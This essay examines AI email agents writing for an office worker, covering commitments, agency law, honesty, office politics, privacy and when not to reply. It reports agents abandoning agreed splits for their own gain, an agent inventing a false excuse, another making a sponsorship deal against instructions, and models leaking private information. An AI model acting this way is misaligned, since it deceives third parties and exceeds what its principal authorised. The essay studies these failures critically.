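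At work the penalty is usually embarrassment. *Rationales for indirect speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) argues that everyday requests can have the same structure, with emotional penalties instead of legal ones. For example, Priya might want one of Tom's analysts to come with the reporting job, but not know whether he would find that reasonable or greedy. If she asks "How have you been staffing it?", Tom can offer the analyst if he is willing, or just answer the question if he isn't.

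Hints work less well in email. Pinker and colleagues suggest that even a transparent hint is easier to tolerate than an open statement, because an open statement creates common knowledge, in which each person knows that the other knows and neither can pretend otherwise. Overhearers can also understand an open statement, but they need context to understand a hint. As an overhearer in Tom's thread, the director might miss or misread Priya's hint. Tom's agent could also spoil the hint by summarizing her email as "Priya wants one of your analysts".

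The 2008 paper offers a theory and a model, not an experiment. It also doesn't make indirectness look especially kind, since the driver's hint works by thwarting an honest officer.

### Five replies to Tom

Priya doesn't have to choose between a promise and a hint. She could send Tom any of these replies:

| Reply | What it commits Priya to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, we'll take over the reporting job from March." | Doing the job from March | Only how her team does it |
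| "Yes, if next year's budget covers the extra hours." | Doing the job if the money comes | Whether the money comes |
| "I can't give you an answer yet. I'll let you know by the 20th." | Saying yes or no by the 20th | Whether she takes the job |
| "Interesting idea. Let's talk about it soon." | A conversation at some point | Almost everything, including whether she likes the idea |
| "No, my team can't take this on." | Nothing she has to do | Very little, though she could change her mind |

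The "Happy to help" draft belongs near the top, although a busy person might skim the words that make the commitment, "so we can plan for March".

A conditional yes commits its sender more than it seems to. If Priya agrees on the condition that the budget comes through, and it does, she can no longer refuse on the grounds that the work would hurt her team's standing. Even "I can't say until I know the budget" has some of this problem, because it suggests that money is her only concern.

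"Interesting idea" commits her less than the other three replies that aren't refusals, but it isn't the safest. Tom may read it as a soft yes and the director may read it as a dodge. It also gives no date, so Tom will have to chase her. A firm no is at least clear, and changing a no to a yes later is usually easier than the reverse.

The middle reply, The Coordinator's Commit-to-commit, probably suits Priya best because it lets her tell Tom truthfully where he stands and when that will change. But it is still a promise, and an agent that doesn't know when the company will settle the budget shouldn't make up a date to make the sentence sound better.

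### When an agent's message binds someone else

Priya and Tom work for the same company, so a court is unlikely to treat her reply as a contract. It might, however, treat her messages to suppliers, customers and job candidates as contracts.

In law, an agent acting for someone else, the principal, has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever the agent can reasonably understand to be part of the task. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who has to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The agent may reasonably pay $95 for a more reliable service even when a $75 one is available, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the threat of having to pay can't deter it from overspending.

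Under the rule of apparent authority, an agent who exceeds their actual authority can still bind the principal if the principal's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe the agent has that authority. Suppose Priya's company makes her a manager and lets her order equipment, but privately limits her to $5,000 an order. If she orders $8,000 worth from a supplier who has no reason to suspect a limit, the company may well have to pay.

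An AI agent doesn't fit this rule neatly, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as a legal agent. People are still generally responsible for what they do with their tools.

American law on electronic contracts supports the same conclusion. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, such programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

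Lawmakers wrote these rules long before language models could write fluent emails, and the rules don't settle whether a casual "Sounds good!" accepts an offer, which still depends on ordinary contract law. The state act gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it. People whose own agent makes the mistake have to rely on the general law of mistake, which can be hard to use against someone who acted in good faith.

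The best-known decision on a company's liability for what its chatbot says is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

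The case is weaker authority for personal agents than its fame suggests. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and didn't rely on apparent authority. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company's public chatbot is different from an assistant in one employee's mailbox. Still, a judge is unlikely to accept "my agent wrote that, not me" more readily from Priya than from the airline.

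More recent commentary takes the same view. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, a 2026 article for actuaries, Li considers it settled that the law attributes an AI agent's actions to its owner, though he is an actuary himself and not a judge. He thinks it is still unsettled how insurers should price the risk, partly because it can be hard to reconstruct what an agent did and why. In one of his examples, which is hypothetical but plausible, an agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person.

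Sebastian Heyneman's agent made a real sponsorship deal in Davos against his instructions. The organizers had no way of seeing those instructions, and they expected him to honor the deal whether or not a court would have enforced it.

An employer could reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve any message, however short, that accepts a price, a deadline or contract terms. It could also tell outsiders that an agent's messages aren't binding until a person confirms them. Such a notice would probably help, because apparent authority depends on what the recipient can reasonably believe, unless the company routinely honored the agent's unconfirmed promises.

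### Do models keep their agreements?

An agent that makes a sensible commitment also has to remember it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested this with a game for two AI agents. Each agent had private projects that needed materials from a shared supply. The agents sent up to five messages each, then separately decided what to buy. If their combined requests for any material exceeded the supply, neither earned anything.

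The agents overdrew the supply in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds, often after they had apparently agreed on how to divide it. A judge model, a language model that grades other models' output, flagged an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of the overdrawn ones. In some cases, an agent proposed a split and then worked out its purchase without referring to that proposal. In others, it proposed a plan, got its partner's consent, and then switched to something more profitable for itself.

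When the researchers showed one pair of models all of each other's projects in advance, misunderstandings about the partner's situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. So an agent with access to every relevant file could still fail to do what it agreed to.

The game also gives some evidence that models agree too quickly. Agents sometimes told their partner exactly what to take, usually in the first message, before either side had explained what it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of these proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. In the first round of games where the projects stayed the same, about two in five of the proposals that agents followed left them with a worse result than they could have had. Priya's agent would make a similar mistake if it accepted Tom's March date before finding out whether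 she had the staff.

There is less evidence here on hedging too much. The judge model flagged agents for avoiding a negotiation or cutting it short in 32.6% of rounds, but that isn't the same as repeatedly sending a colleague noncommittal emails.

These figures are rough because the judge model's labels agreed only moderately with people's, and Yao and colleagues couldn't always tell whether an agent had lost track of an agreement or decided to break it. Newer models may do better than the three they tested. The agents also didn't have to face colleagues afterward, and a human negotiator in the same position might break a few agreements too.

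Yao and colleagues recommend giving agents support for keeping commitments. The Coordinator's list of promises would be a reasonable model. If the software kept the list outside the conversation and checked it before each message, the agent wouldn't have to find an old promise in a long thread, and shortening the thread wouldn't erase the promise.

### Leaving a question open without deceiving anyone

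Strategic ambiguity is sometimes dishonest. A useful test is what Tom will believe after reading Priya's email. If he knows that she hasn't decided, she has left the matter open. If he thinks she will probably agree when she has already decided to refuse, she has misled him, even if everything she wrote is true.

The same sentence can be honest one day and misleading the next. "I'll see what we can do" is honest on Monday, when Priya means to look into it. If she decides on Tuesday to refuse, it is misleading to send that sentence on Wednesday to put off an argument. An agent can't tell from the wording alone whether the sentence is honest; it also has to know what she has decided.

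Priya doesn't have to give Tom all her reasons, so she can leave out her worry that her team will be seen as the place to send other departments' chores. But if she says the budget is the only obstacle, she misleads him, and he may waste a week finding the money.

AI companies' published rules on what their models may say differ in how directly they cover email recipients. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies or technically true statements that create false impressions. The constitution's standards of professional conduct include not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent that side's interests.

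The constitution is also stricter about vagueness than Eisenberg would be. Under it, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and should generally avoid being deliberately vague, though it may openly decline to answer. "I can't give you an answer yet" meets this standard, but "Interesting idea" may not if Priya has already decided against the idea.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published during 2025, has a rule against misleading the user, whether by lying or by deliberately withholding important information. When an agent writes to Tom for Priya, Priya is the user, so Tom's protection has to come from other parts of the document, such as the limits on helping people cause harm. Those limits would presumably stop an agent from defrauding him, but they give less guidance about a harmless false excuse.

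Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is not evidence that the models do. They also leave it unclear whose assertion an email is when an agent writes it. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions, not to things like a persuasive essay that a user requested. If Priya reads a draft and sends it, the assertion seems to be hers. If the agent writes and sends the email alone, Tom still reads it as hers, although she has asserted nothing. The rule against deceiving third parties is a better guide because it applies whoever the author is.

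### White lies and invented excuses

Suppose Priya wants to skip a lunch that Tom has organized and tells her agent to decline. The agent writes, "Sorry, I'm with a client all afternoon." Nobody told it that. Most refusals it has seen include a reason, so it supplied a plausible one.

People often tell lies like this, but they usually remember telling them. Priya doesn't know that she is supposed to be with a client, so Tom may find her at her desk at two o'clock and blame her for a lie she didn't know about. The excuse could also reach the client, or contradict the calendar her colleagues can see. An agent should therefore never make up a reason, even if its principal doesn't mind white lies.

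What the agent should do is less clear if Priya supplies the lie herself, for example by writing "Tell him I've got the dentist." Human assistants have for decades told callers that the boss was in a meeting when he wasn't. Such excuses spare people's feelings, and many recipients half expect them. An agent that lectured Priya about lying would be tiresome, and she could easily type the excuse herself.

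But if agents readily wrote false excuses for everyone, recipients would have good reason to doubt the true ones. A model that will deceive Tom for Priya's convenience will presumably also deceive her when that suits someone else.

Usually the agent can avoid the problem by leaving out the reason. "I can't make it on Thursday, sorry. Are you free for coffee next week?" is true if Priya wants the coffee. Some employees in Robertson and colleagues' interviews said that a refusal without a reason can seem cold, so the agent could ask Priya whether she has a real reason she'd like to give.

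Ordinary courtesies don't need the same scrutiny. Few people take "Hope you're well" as a factual claim or make plans based on it. "Happy to help" is just as conventional in most emails, but if it answers Tom's request, he will read it as the sender's agreement to do the reporting in March.

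## Can an agent read office politics?

Tom copied the director on his request, and Priya can't decide how to answer until she has some idea why he did. Office politics is largely about questions like this, such as who wants what, who owes whom a favor, and who will look bad if something goes wrong. An agent that misjudges the answers may write a polite, honest email that still harms the person it works for.

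### Why managers keep things out of writing

The sociologist Robert Jackall spent many months interviewing and watching American managers for his book *Moral Mazes* (1988). His main research sites were a chemical company, a textile firm and a public relations firm, according to a published interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006). He found that above a certain level, managers' careers depended less on results than on whether their superiors felt comfortable with them. Managers had to keep the boss informed and could never bypass or publicly contradict the boss.

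Bosses often avoided giving precise orders. One executive told Jackall that if he told people exactly what to do and it failed, he lost the right to criticize them. A vague order also spared the boss from learning about anything unpleasant people had to do to carry it out.

A written record upsets this arrangement because it shows what the boss knew and when. People can reinterpret or deny a conversation more easily than a memo. Jackall describes an engineer called Wilson, who worked on the cleanup of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and wrote a memo about the illegal disposal of radioactive sewage. His boss answered that he didn't need such a memo and that it wasted both men's time. An agent asked to report problems clearly would probably have written much the same memo.

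According to Jackall's book, as described in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a manager who reports a serious problem up the chain risks making the boss look negligent for having missed it. The manager therefore often mentions it informally to others, until the right people know and nobody is on record as having raised it. An email agent is badly placed to do this because everything it sends is a record, so the most useful thing it could do is suggest a phone call.

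But managers also write more when they are frightened. In a crisis, the managers Jackall studied wrote many memos to get their views on record, and some people judged how dangerous an issue was by the amount of paper. An agent following a simple rule such as "put less in writing" would therefore fail its principal just when they most needed a record.

The blogger srconstantin (2019) notes in *Book Recommendations* that the most cynical managers may have been the most willing to talk to Jackall. The companies he studied were also large hierarchies run almost entirely by men. Jackall told Laroche that he hadn't done extensive fieldwork in decentralized firms, but conversations with people who worked in them made him suspect that personal ties matter even more there. The book is good evidence that these habits exist, but not of how common they are in an office like Priya's.

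### Who gets a copy

According to *Strategic Uses of Electronic Mail in Organisations* (1996), most early research assumed that people use email mainly because it transmits messages efficiently. The copy field is a good reason to doubt this. In *Configuring Audiences*, Zhang, Pennebaker and colleagues treat the choice of who receives a message, and in what role, as a decision that complements the choice of words.

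*Kopi til sjefen* ("Copy to the boss"), by the Norwegian researcher Karianne Skovholt (2010), describes two familiar office situations. In the first, two colleagues are discussing something by email when one adds the boss. The other wonders whether this is a request for support, a way of telling tales or a sign of open conflict. In the second, someone whose two reminders got no result copies the boss on the third, hoping that a witness will speed things up. The recipient may take the copy as an accusation even if the sender meant it as a nudge.

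In a 2006 study of a work group at a telecommunications company, Skovholt and Svennevig found that people generally copied others on emails to share knowledge about ongoing projects, though they sometimes did it to put pressure on a recipient. In *The snowball of emails we deal with*, Machili, Angouri and Harwood (2019) concluded from email chains and interviews that employees also use copies to display their professional achievements. The ambitious managers Jackall described sent "visibility memos" for a similar reason.

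The address line doesn't show why Tom copied the director. The director may have asked to be kept informed, or Tom may want a witness or credit for tidying up the reporting.

Priya's agent also has to choose who receives the reply. If it answers only Tom, the director may think Priya ignored the request, but if it answers both, she can't be as frank. Blind copying would be worse, because experiments have found that recipients consider it less moral than open copying and see people who do it as less suited to leading a team. An agent could reasonably correct a typo without asking Priya, but it should ask before adding or removing a recipient.

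### Rank in the wording

Some office politics shows in the wording of emails. In 2012, the computer scientist Eric Gilbert studied emails from Enron, the American energy company whose messages became public after it collapsed. He compared what people wrote to their superiors with what they wrote to everyone else. The phrase "thought you would" was a strong sign that the recipient outranked the sender, while "let's discuss" suggested the opposite. This makes sense, since someone who writes "let's discuss" is deciding what happens next.

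A model can learn such patterns. An agent that has read hundreds of Priya's emails to her own team might write "Let's discuss" to the director, and knowing the director's rank could prevent that. A staff directory would usually be a better source for rank than phrases from one failed company.

Possible future rank matters too. The managers Jackall studied were careful with their equals partly because a colleague they criticized could become their boss after the next reorganization. Tom and Priya are peers on the organization chart, but if people expect Tom to get the next promotion, Priya may want to write to him a little differently.

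### Facts that belong to another conversation

An agent can also choose the right audience and tone but include something that audience shouldn't see. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why this is wrong even when the information isn't secret. In her view, the norms of the setting in which someone shared information still apply when it is passed on. Whether passing it on is appropriate depends on whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it was shared. Changing any one of these can break the norms.

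Suppose Tom told Priya in confidence that his department's audit had gone badly. Her agent finds his message and begins its reply, "I know the audit has been hard on your team." That would be kind in an email to Tom alone, but the same sentence exposes him if the director is copied. The agent that put three lawyers in one thread made a similar mistake.

Such mistakes are easier to make because of how chat models receive text. Chen and colleagues note that standard formats put human input under a single "user" role and that the model works from one context. Tom's confidential message and his new request may therefore end up side by side, and unless the software labels them, the model has to infer that they came with different expectations.

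PrivacyLens, a 2024 test by Yijia Shao, Diyi Yang and colleagues, examined whether models follow privacy norms during tasks such as writing an email from a user's files. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when the researchers asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable. Both models are long out of date, so these rates may not apply to current agents. But the results are a good reason not to trust an agent just because it can explain a privacy norm correctly.

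### Five difficult emails

Nguyen and colleagues built a game, HR Simulator, to compare how people and models handle delicate situations at work. The player is a human resources officer at a fictional company, NeuroGrid, and has to solve each problem by email. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays the employees who reply, grades the result and, in the last two scenarios, makes up what happens afterward.

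| Scenario | What the player must do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Private office | Refuse a new engineer's request for an office without dampening his enthusiasm | He accepts the refusal; what he really thinks matters less |
| Advertisement | Reconcile two colleagues who blame each other for missed deadlines | Both are reconciled, in their private thoughts as well as their replies |
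| Return to the office | Persuade a remote worker with a new baby to come in three days a week | He agrees in writing; what he really thinks doesn't matter |
| Unhappy veteran | Find out what is bothering a quiet engineer who doesn't fully know himself | The emails touch on the real cause and offer a relevant solution |
| Rehiring | Offer an investor's son his job back if he understands why he lost it | He recognizes the cause and proposes solutions, and the story ends well |

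The researchers analyzed more than 600 emails. People passed in 23.5% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well, passing in 22% to 28%, while the best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed in 48% and 54%.

People's emails usually did better after a model rewrote them, and some of the rewritten emails also beat what the model wrote alone. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed about 40% of the time by themselves and almost always when they started from a person's draft. Qwen 3 gained 55 percentage points in the scenario with the unhappy engineer. The rewritten emails beat the models' own emails less consistently when other models did the grading.

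The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's were more varied. When a model rewrote people's emails, they became more like the models' own, and the emails that had differed most changed most. One player had told the quarreling colleagues that they would both be fired if they didn't work together. The model's version was warm and expressed appreciation.

Models had trouble making emails curt and casual. A version of Qwen 3 failed at this until the researchers gave it examples written by people. This could be a nuisance at work, where two blunt lines may be normal between close colleagues and a complaint sometimes has to sound like a complaint. If an agent gives all of Priya's emails the same warm, formal tone, it also becomes harder for the director to tell when she is annoyed.

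### What the pass rates measure

The pass rates measure how often a message persuaded GPT-4o to write an agreeable reply and then approve of the outcome. The strongest model writers still generally beat people when the researchers used three other models as judges, so their advantage is less likely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o. But no real employee received the emails, so the results don't show how employees would react or that models are better than people at office politics.

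The characters also followed written instructions. One of the quarreling colleagues, for example, would make peace if the email explained the other's point of view, showed an understanding of his own, mentioned cutting the advertisement's content and didn't blame either person alone. He could accept other equally convincing arguments, but a long email that covered every angle had a good chance of meeting these conditions.

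The models did worse in a second comparison, where the researchers asked them to write emails about as long as people's. Kimi K2 fell to 30% and Qwen 3 to 14%. People also fell, from 23.5% to 6%, although the change should have affected only the models' emails. The researchers don't explain this drop, so it is hard to say how much of the models' lead came from length.

The definition of success is an even bigger problem. In the return-to-office scenario, the employee has to agree in writing, and the judge's instructions say his real opinion doesn't matter. If he agreed and then began looking for another job, the email would still pass. A manager who cared about politics would want to know what he really thought.

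The task also tells the player not to mention the company's poor results to him, and the rehiring task forbids revealing internal politics. The judge's instructions include neither restriction, so an email could violate either one and still pass.

The human players weren't a very demanding comparison either. One answered the engineer who wanted an office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem." Nguyen and colleagues say that some curt emails conveyed annoyance after repeated failures, and the pass rate counts those attempts too. The players didn't have to work with the recipient afterward. Experienced HR staff writing to real colleagues would surely take more care.

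The study does suggest that a model can help someone who knows what to say but words it badly. That would help Priya only once she knows what to say.

### Which models reward tact

Nguyen and colleagues also had ten models rank the emails, and the stronger models ranked more tactful ones higher. By tact they mean getting the message across without saying too much or creating trouble later. In the private office scenario, weaker models favored emails that reminded the engineer of his higher salary, while stronger models judged this condescending or risky.

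The researchers measured the difference using emails that two judges had placed more than 20 positions apart in a ranking of 66. The emails that stronger models preferred averaged 4.27 out of 7 for tact, compared with 3.84 for those that weaker models preferred. The pattern was clear in three of the five scenarios. Politeness explained the disagreement less well, since both stronger and weaker models favored polite emails.

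The researchers decided what counted as tactful in each scenario, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, any paragraph that mentioned the engineer's salary had to get the lowest score, even though the player's instructions had presented the higher salary as part of the trade-off. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the stronger judges, also assigned the tact scores, which could have helped produce the result. But Grok 4 Fast, from the weaker group, gave broadly similar scores, so the choice of scorer probably doesn't fully explain the result.

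The researchers also use tact to explain why a person's draft helped some models. The emails GPT-4o most preferred in the private office scenario scored between 3.17 and 3.83 for tact. People's emails were too blunt, averaging 3.04, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's were too tactful, averaging 4.28. After Claude rewrote people's drafts, the average was 3.89. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as within the preferred range, but it is slightly above it. Their explanation is still plausible.

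More capable judges also agreed more often about which emails should pass. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best judges reached about 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues worry that if models read and filter workplace email, people will start writing to suit the models. This could happen without anyone intending it. If the director's agent ranks warm, formal messages higher, Priya will learn to write them, even if the director prefers two plain sentences.

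### Skill and access

To handle a political situation, an agent needs access to the facts and the skill to interpret them and choose suitable words. HR Simulator mostly tests skill, because the player's instructions contain nearly all the relevant facts, including the remote worker's commute and the two colleagues' complaints about each other. The scenario with the unhappy engineer is more realistic because the player has to ask questions to find out what is wrong.

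The managers Jackall studied kept much of what they knew about each other in their heads, such as who had worked for whom, who had embarrassed whom in a meeting and who had kept calm under pressure. They were also vaguest in public about the most troublesome problems. An agent working from their email is therefore likely to know least about the matters where politics matters most.

Better reasoning can't make up for missing information if the evidence fits every explanation equally well. Suppose Priya's agent estimates a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that the director proposed moving the reporting job.

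If Tom would have written the same email whether or not the director proposed the move, the estimate stays at 30%, however capable the model is. But Priya might have seen Tom leaving the director's office the day before, looking pleased. If that is four times as likely when the director proposed the move, it multiplies the odds by four, to 12 to 7, or about 63%. Priya may then reach a better conclusion than the agent because she had evidence it lacked.

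Even when an agent has the facts, it needs skill to interpret them. One manager at the textile firm was fired so indirectly that he didn't realize it until the next day. A good model might have understood the message at once. Reading too much into a remark can also cause trouble. When the firm's new chief executive expressed mild concern about the cost of rental cars, the firm had a strict system for monitoring mileage by the next day. An agent that treated every passing comment from the director as an order could produce the same result much faster.

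Companies could give agents more access, for instance to calendars and meeting transcripts. A calendar entry might show that Tom met the director on Monday. But if people know that an agent is listening to a meeting, they will probably save off-the-record remarks until it ends, so the transcripts might not give the agent any more of what Priya needs.

Priya could also tell the agent what she knows, though this would create the kind of record that Jackall's managers avoided. A note such as "Tom is embarrassed about the audit, and the director doubts my team" would help the agent write a better reply, but it would be very awkward if her employer read the note or the agent quoted it in the wrong thread. For this email, she could tell the agent not to promise anything or mention the audit, without explaining why.

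### Would a skilled agent make politics worse?

An agent that is good at office politics could help preserve an office's worst habits. Suppose Priya's team finishes a project and she asks the agent to write an announcement. The agent can see from the project files that a junior analyst did most of the work. Jackall found that credit tends to flow upward and that people give it where it is prudent, so a politically skilled draft might thank the director first and leave out the analyst. Priya might have felt uncomfortable leaving the analyst out herself, but she may not notice the omission in the agent's draft.

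Hiding bad news can do more damage. According to a 1999 column in America's Network, Jackall's chemical company ignored a $6 million maintenance job until it became a $150 million disaster. Managers had put off the decision because making it early was politically risky. Agents could make such delays more common if they help everyone word warnings so softly that nobody has to act on them.

An agent can understand office politics without taking part in it. An agent that can't tell why a message would humiliate someone will sometimes humiliate them by accident, and the person it works for will get the blame. Understanding politics can also help the people who suffer most from unwritten rules. A new employee with no well-connected friend at the company could ask an agent why a colleague might have copied the boss on an email, and get several possible explanations instead of assuming the worst.

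This reply is convincing for an agent that reads and advises, but weaker for one that writes, because the person it writes for may want the behavior that harms everyone else. A reasonable limit would let the agent help choose the wording, the timing and whom to tell first about a problem, but not help keep the problem from someone who needs to know in time to act.

Suppose Priya discovers that the figures in Tom's reports have been wrong for months. A clumsy agent might announce this in a reply to Tom and the director. A more skilled one could suggest that she call Tom first, so that he can tell the director himself that afternoon. It could also remind her to tell the director the next morning if he hasn't.

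## When is it right not to reply?

While Priya is on the phone to Tom about the wrong figures, his email stays unanswered, and the director, who also received it, may wonder why. People leave emails unanswered for different reasons, and the sender often can't tell which. An agent has the same difficulty when other people don't reply, and it also has to judge when the person it works for shouldn't reply.

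| What the silence means | Example | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| No need to reply | Tom sends the minutes of a meeting | The email asks for nothing, or the thread has run its course |
| Refusal | A vendor offers Priya the same product for the third time | The earlier offers got no answer either |
| Delay | Priya is waiting for the budget | She usually answers Tom, and his question needs facts she doesn't have yet |
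| Displeasure | Tom criticized her team in front of the director | She answers other people that day, but not him |
| Leaving it to someone else | A customer's question goes to six people | Another person on the list normally handles such questions |

These clues are easy to misread. *Online Pauses and Silence*, by Kalman and Rafaeli, describes a 2001 study by Cramton of 13 teams spread across several countries. The study found that interpreting a colleague's silence was the most common problem. It came up in every team, and members sometimes couldn't tell whether they had reached a decision.

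It is also very common not to reply, even to a request. In *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, Yang, Dumais and colleagues (2017) studied a year of email from a technology company that later closed. Recipients replied to 14.81% of the emails that an automatic classifier marked as containing a request, and to 7.45% of the others. Some senders presumably got their answer by phone or in person, which the data don't show.

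Emails to three to five people had the highest reply rate, about 10%, and the rate fell with more recipients. Yang and colleagues suggest that people on a long list expect somebody else to answer. Agents could make this worse or cause the opposite problem. If a customer emails a question to six people who all use agents, each agent could leave it to the others, so that nobody answers, or all six could send replies that may not agree.

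People often have a good reason to delay a reply. In *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior*, Awadallah, Lin and colleagues (2019) note that people put off emails until they have more time or the right information. An agent always has time, but it may also lack the information it needs to reply.

Some people think almost every email deserves an answer. An article from Rice Business quotes one person who answers all of them, if only to say that an offer isn't a fit. Another would exempt only unsolicited sales pitches, but finds that answering everyone leaves less time for each reply. An agent has time to politely decline every offer, but the person it works for may not have decided to decline, and a vendor who gets a friendly no may take it as an invitation to keep talking.

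### How long a pause can last

*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) analyzed emails between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users who had each sent the other at least five replies. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The accounts were mostly personal, and the figures leave out emails that never got a reply, so they overstate how responsive people are.

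Users answered a smaller share of their email as more of it arrived, from about 25% on quiet days to less than 5% on days with around 100 emails. The share also fell for email from people the user had written to, so advertising doesn't fully explain the drop. If a busy colleague doesn't reply, that is therefore poor evidence that they're displeased.

In *Pauses and Response Latencies*, Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2006) examined more than 150,000 responses and suggested that a pause becomes silence after ten times the average response time. At one American corporation, that was about 12 days, and only 3% of replies took that long. If Tom takes three hours on average to answer Priya, the same rule would count him as silent after 30 hours.

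To see how people react to silence, Kalman and Rafaeli asked 55 MBA students in Israel to imagine they were hiring someone for a sales job. After the interview, they had emailed the candidate a question about his experience. He answered after a day, after two weeks, or not at all for over a month. Among participants who leaned one way or the other, 57% would have recommended him if he answered after a day, and 19% if he hadn't answered.

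Silence did more harm to a candidate who had impressed readers than to one who hadn't, perhaps because they expected little of the less impressive one. The impressive candidate also seemed much less likable if he answered after two weeks without explaining the delay. If he never answered, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Kalman and Rafaeli think complete silence leaves room for an innocent explanation. Each version had only about nine readers, so this is a hint at most. Still, an agent that finds a forgotten email should probably suggest that its principal acknowledge the delay.

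Rank also matters. Kalman and Rafaeli cite experiments by Sheldon and colleagues in which people judged a delay more kindly when it came from a high-status partner. When Priya and the director email each other, replying late is therefore riskier for Priya than for the director.

People also overestimate how soon others want an answer. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight experiments with 4,004 people. In one, public employees in Spain recalled nonurgent emails they had either received from or sent to colleagues outside working hours. On a scale from 1 to 7, receivers rated the sender's wish for an immediate answer at 3.64, while senders rated their own at 2.63.

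The two groups recalled different emails, and senders may not like to admit wanting a colleague to work on a Saturday. But the gap appeared in all eight experiments, including several in which both groups imagined the same situation. A short note from the sender saying the email wasn't urgent reduced receivers' estimates.

Priya's feeling that she must answer tonight is therefore probably too strong, and an agent that acted on it would send too many late replies. Those replies could put pressure on her colleagues, who wouldn't know that Priya was asleep when her email arrived at 11 pm.

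### Why language models lean toward answering

Chat models learn mostly from conversations in which every message gets an answer, so they see few examples where the right response is not to reply. Later training often rewards the better of two answers, and an empty answer is rarely one of the two. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) points out that researchers usually give models fixed turns even in settings where people would speak whenever they liked.

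An incoming email also looks like a task to an email agent, and replying is the most obvious way to finish it. The AI Village agents went further and sent unsolicited emails to strangers.

*DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to decide when to stay silent. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and the researchers reserved one token to mean "say nothing". If the model outputs that token first, the software posts no message.

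Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote the training examples, which were group discussions among two to six people and an AI assistant called Nexus. Nexus speaks exactly once in each discussion, for instance to correct a mistake about why the American emergency number is 911. The model being trained had to contribute something useful at that turn and produce the silent token at the others.

Before this training, with instructions alone, the model stayed silent on 81.72% of the turns where silence was right. Afterwards, it did so on 96.59% of them. At those rates, 100 emails that need no reply would get about 18 replies before training and three after. However, the measure covers only turns where silence was right, so a model that never spoke would score 100%.

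The discussions are also very different from email. A model wrote all of them, and Nexus had no relationship with anyone, so it lost nothing by staying quiet, but if Priya's agent wrongly stays quiet, Tom will blame Priya.

Eckhaus and colleagues built an agent that decides whether to speak before it writes anything. A scheduler repeatedly reads the conversation and decides whether to wait or send a message, and a generator writes the message only after the scheduler decides to send one. In a group of n people, the scheduler gets a prompt to speak up if the agent has sent less than 1/n of the messages, and one to listen if it has sent more.

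The agent played in 21 games of Mafia, in which players discuss by text which of them secretly belong to the mafia. Talking too much or too little can look suspicious. The agent sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime round, compared with 4.54 for people, and the gaps between its messages were similar to theirs. Its writing differed more from theirs. Its messages were about 11 words long, compared with about four for people, and a simple classifier could almost always distinguish the two.

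After the games, 59.6% of players correctly named the agent, compared with about 15% for random guessing. Eckhaus and colleagues still take this as a sign that people struggled to detect it.

The 1/n rule would be a bad one for email, since someone copied into a thread of eight people doesn't need to write an eighth of the messages. A better idea to borrow is separating the decision whether to reply from the decision about what to say. A principal may send a polished draft just because it is there, so an agent that decides whether to reply before it drafts anything could prevent some needless replies.

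### Reply, ask or wait

An agent could make that first decision as LookOut did. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes this 1999 Microsoft program, which read the email its user opened and helped to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks.

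The same reasoning works for replies. Let p be the probability that the sender expects a reply. Cs is the cost of silence when the sender does expect one, Cr is the cost of replying when the sender doesn't, and Ca is the cost of asking the principal. The expected costs are:

silence = p × Cs

reply = (1 − p) × Cr

ask = Ca

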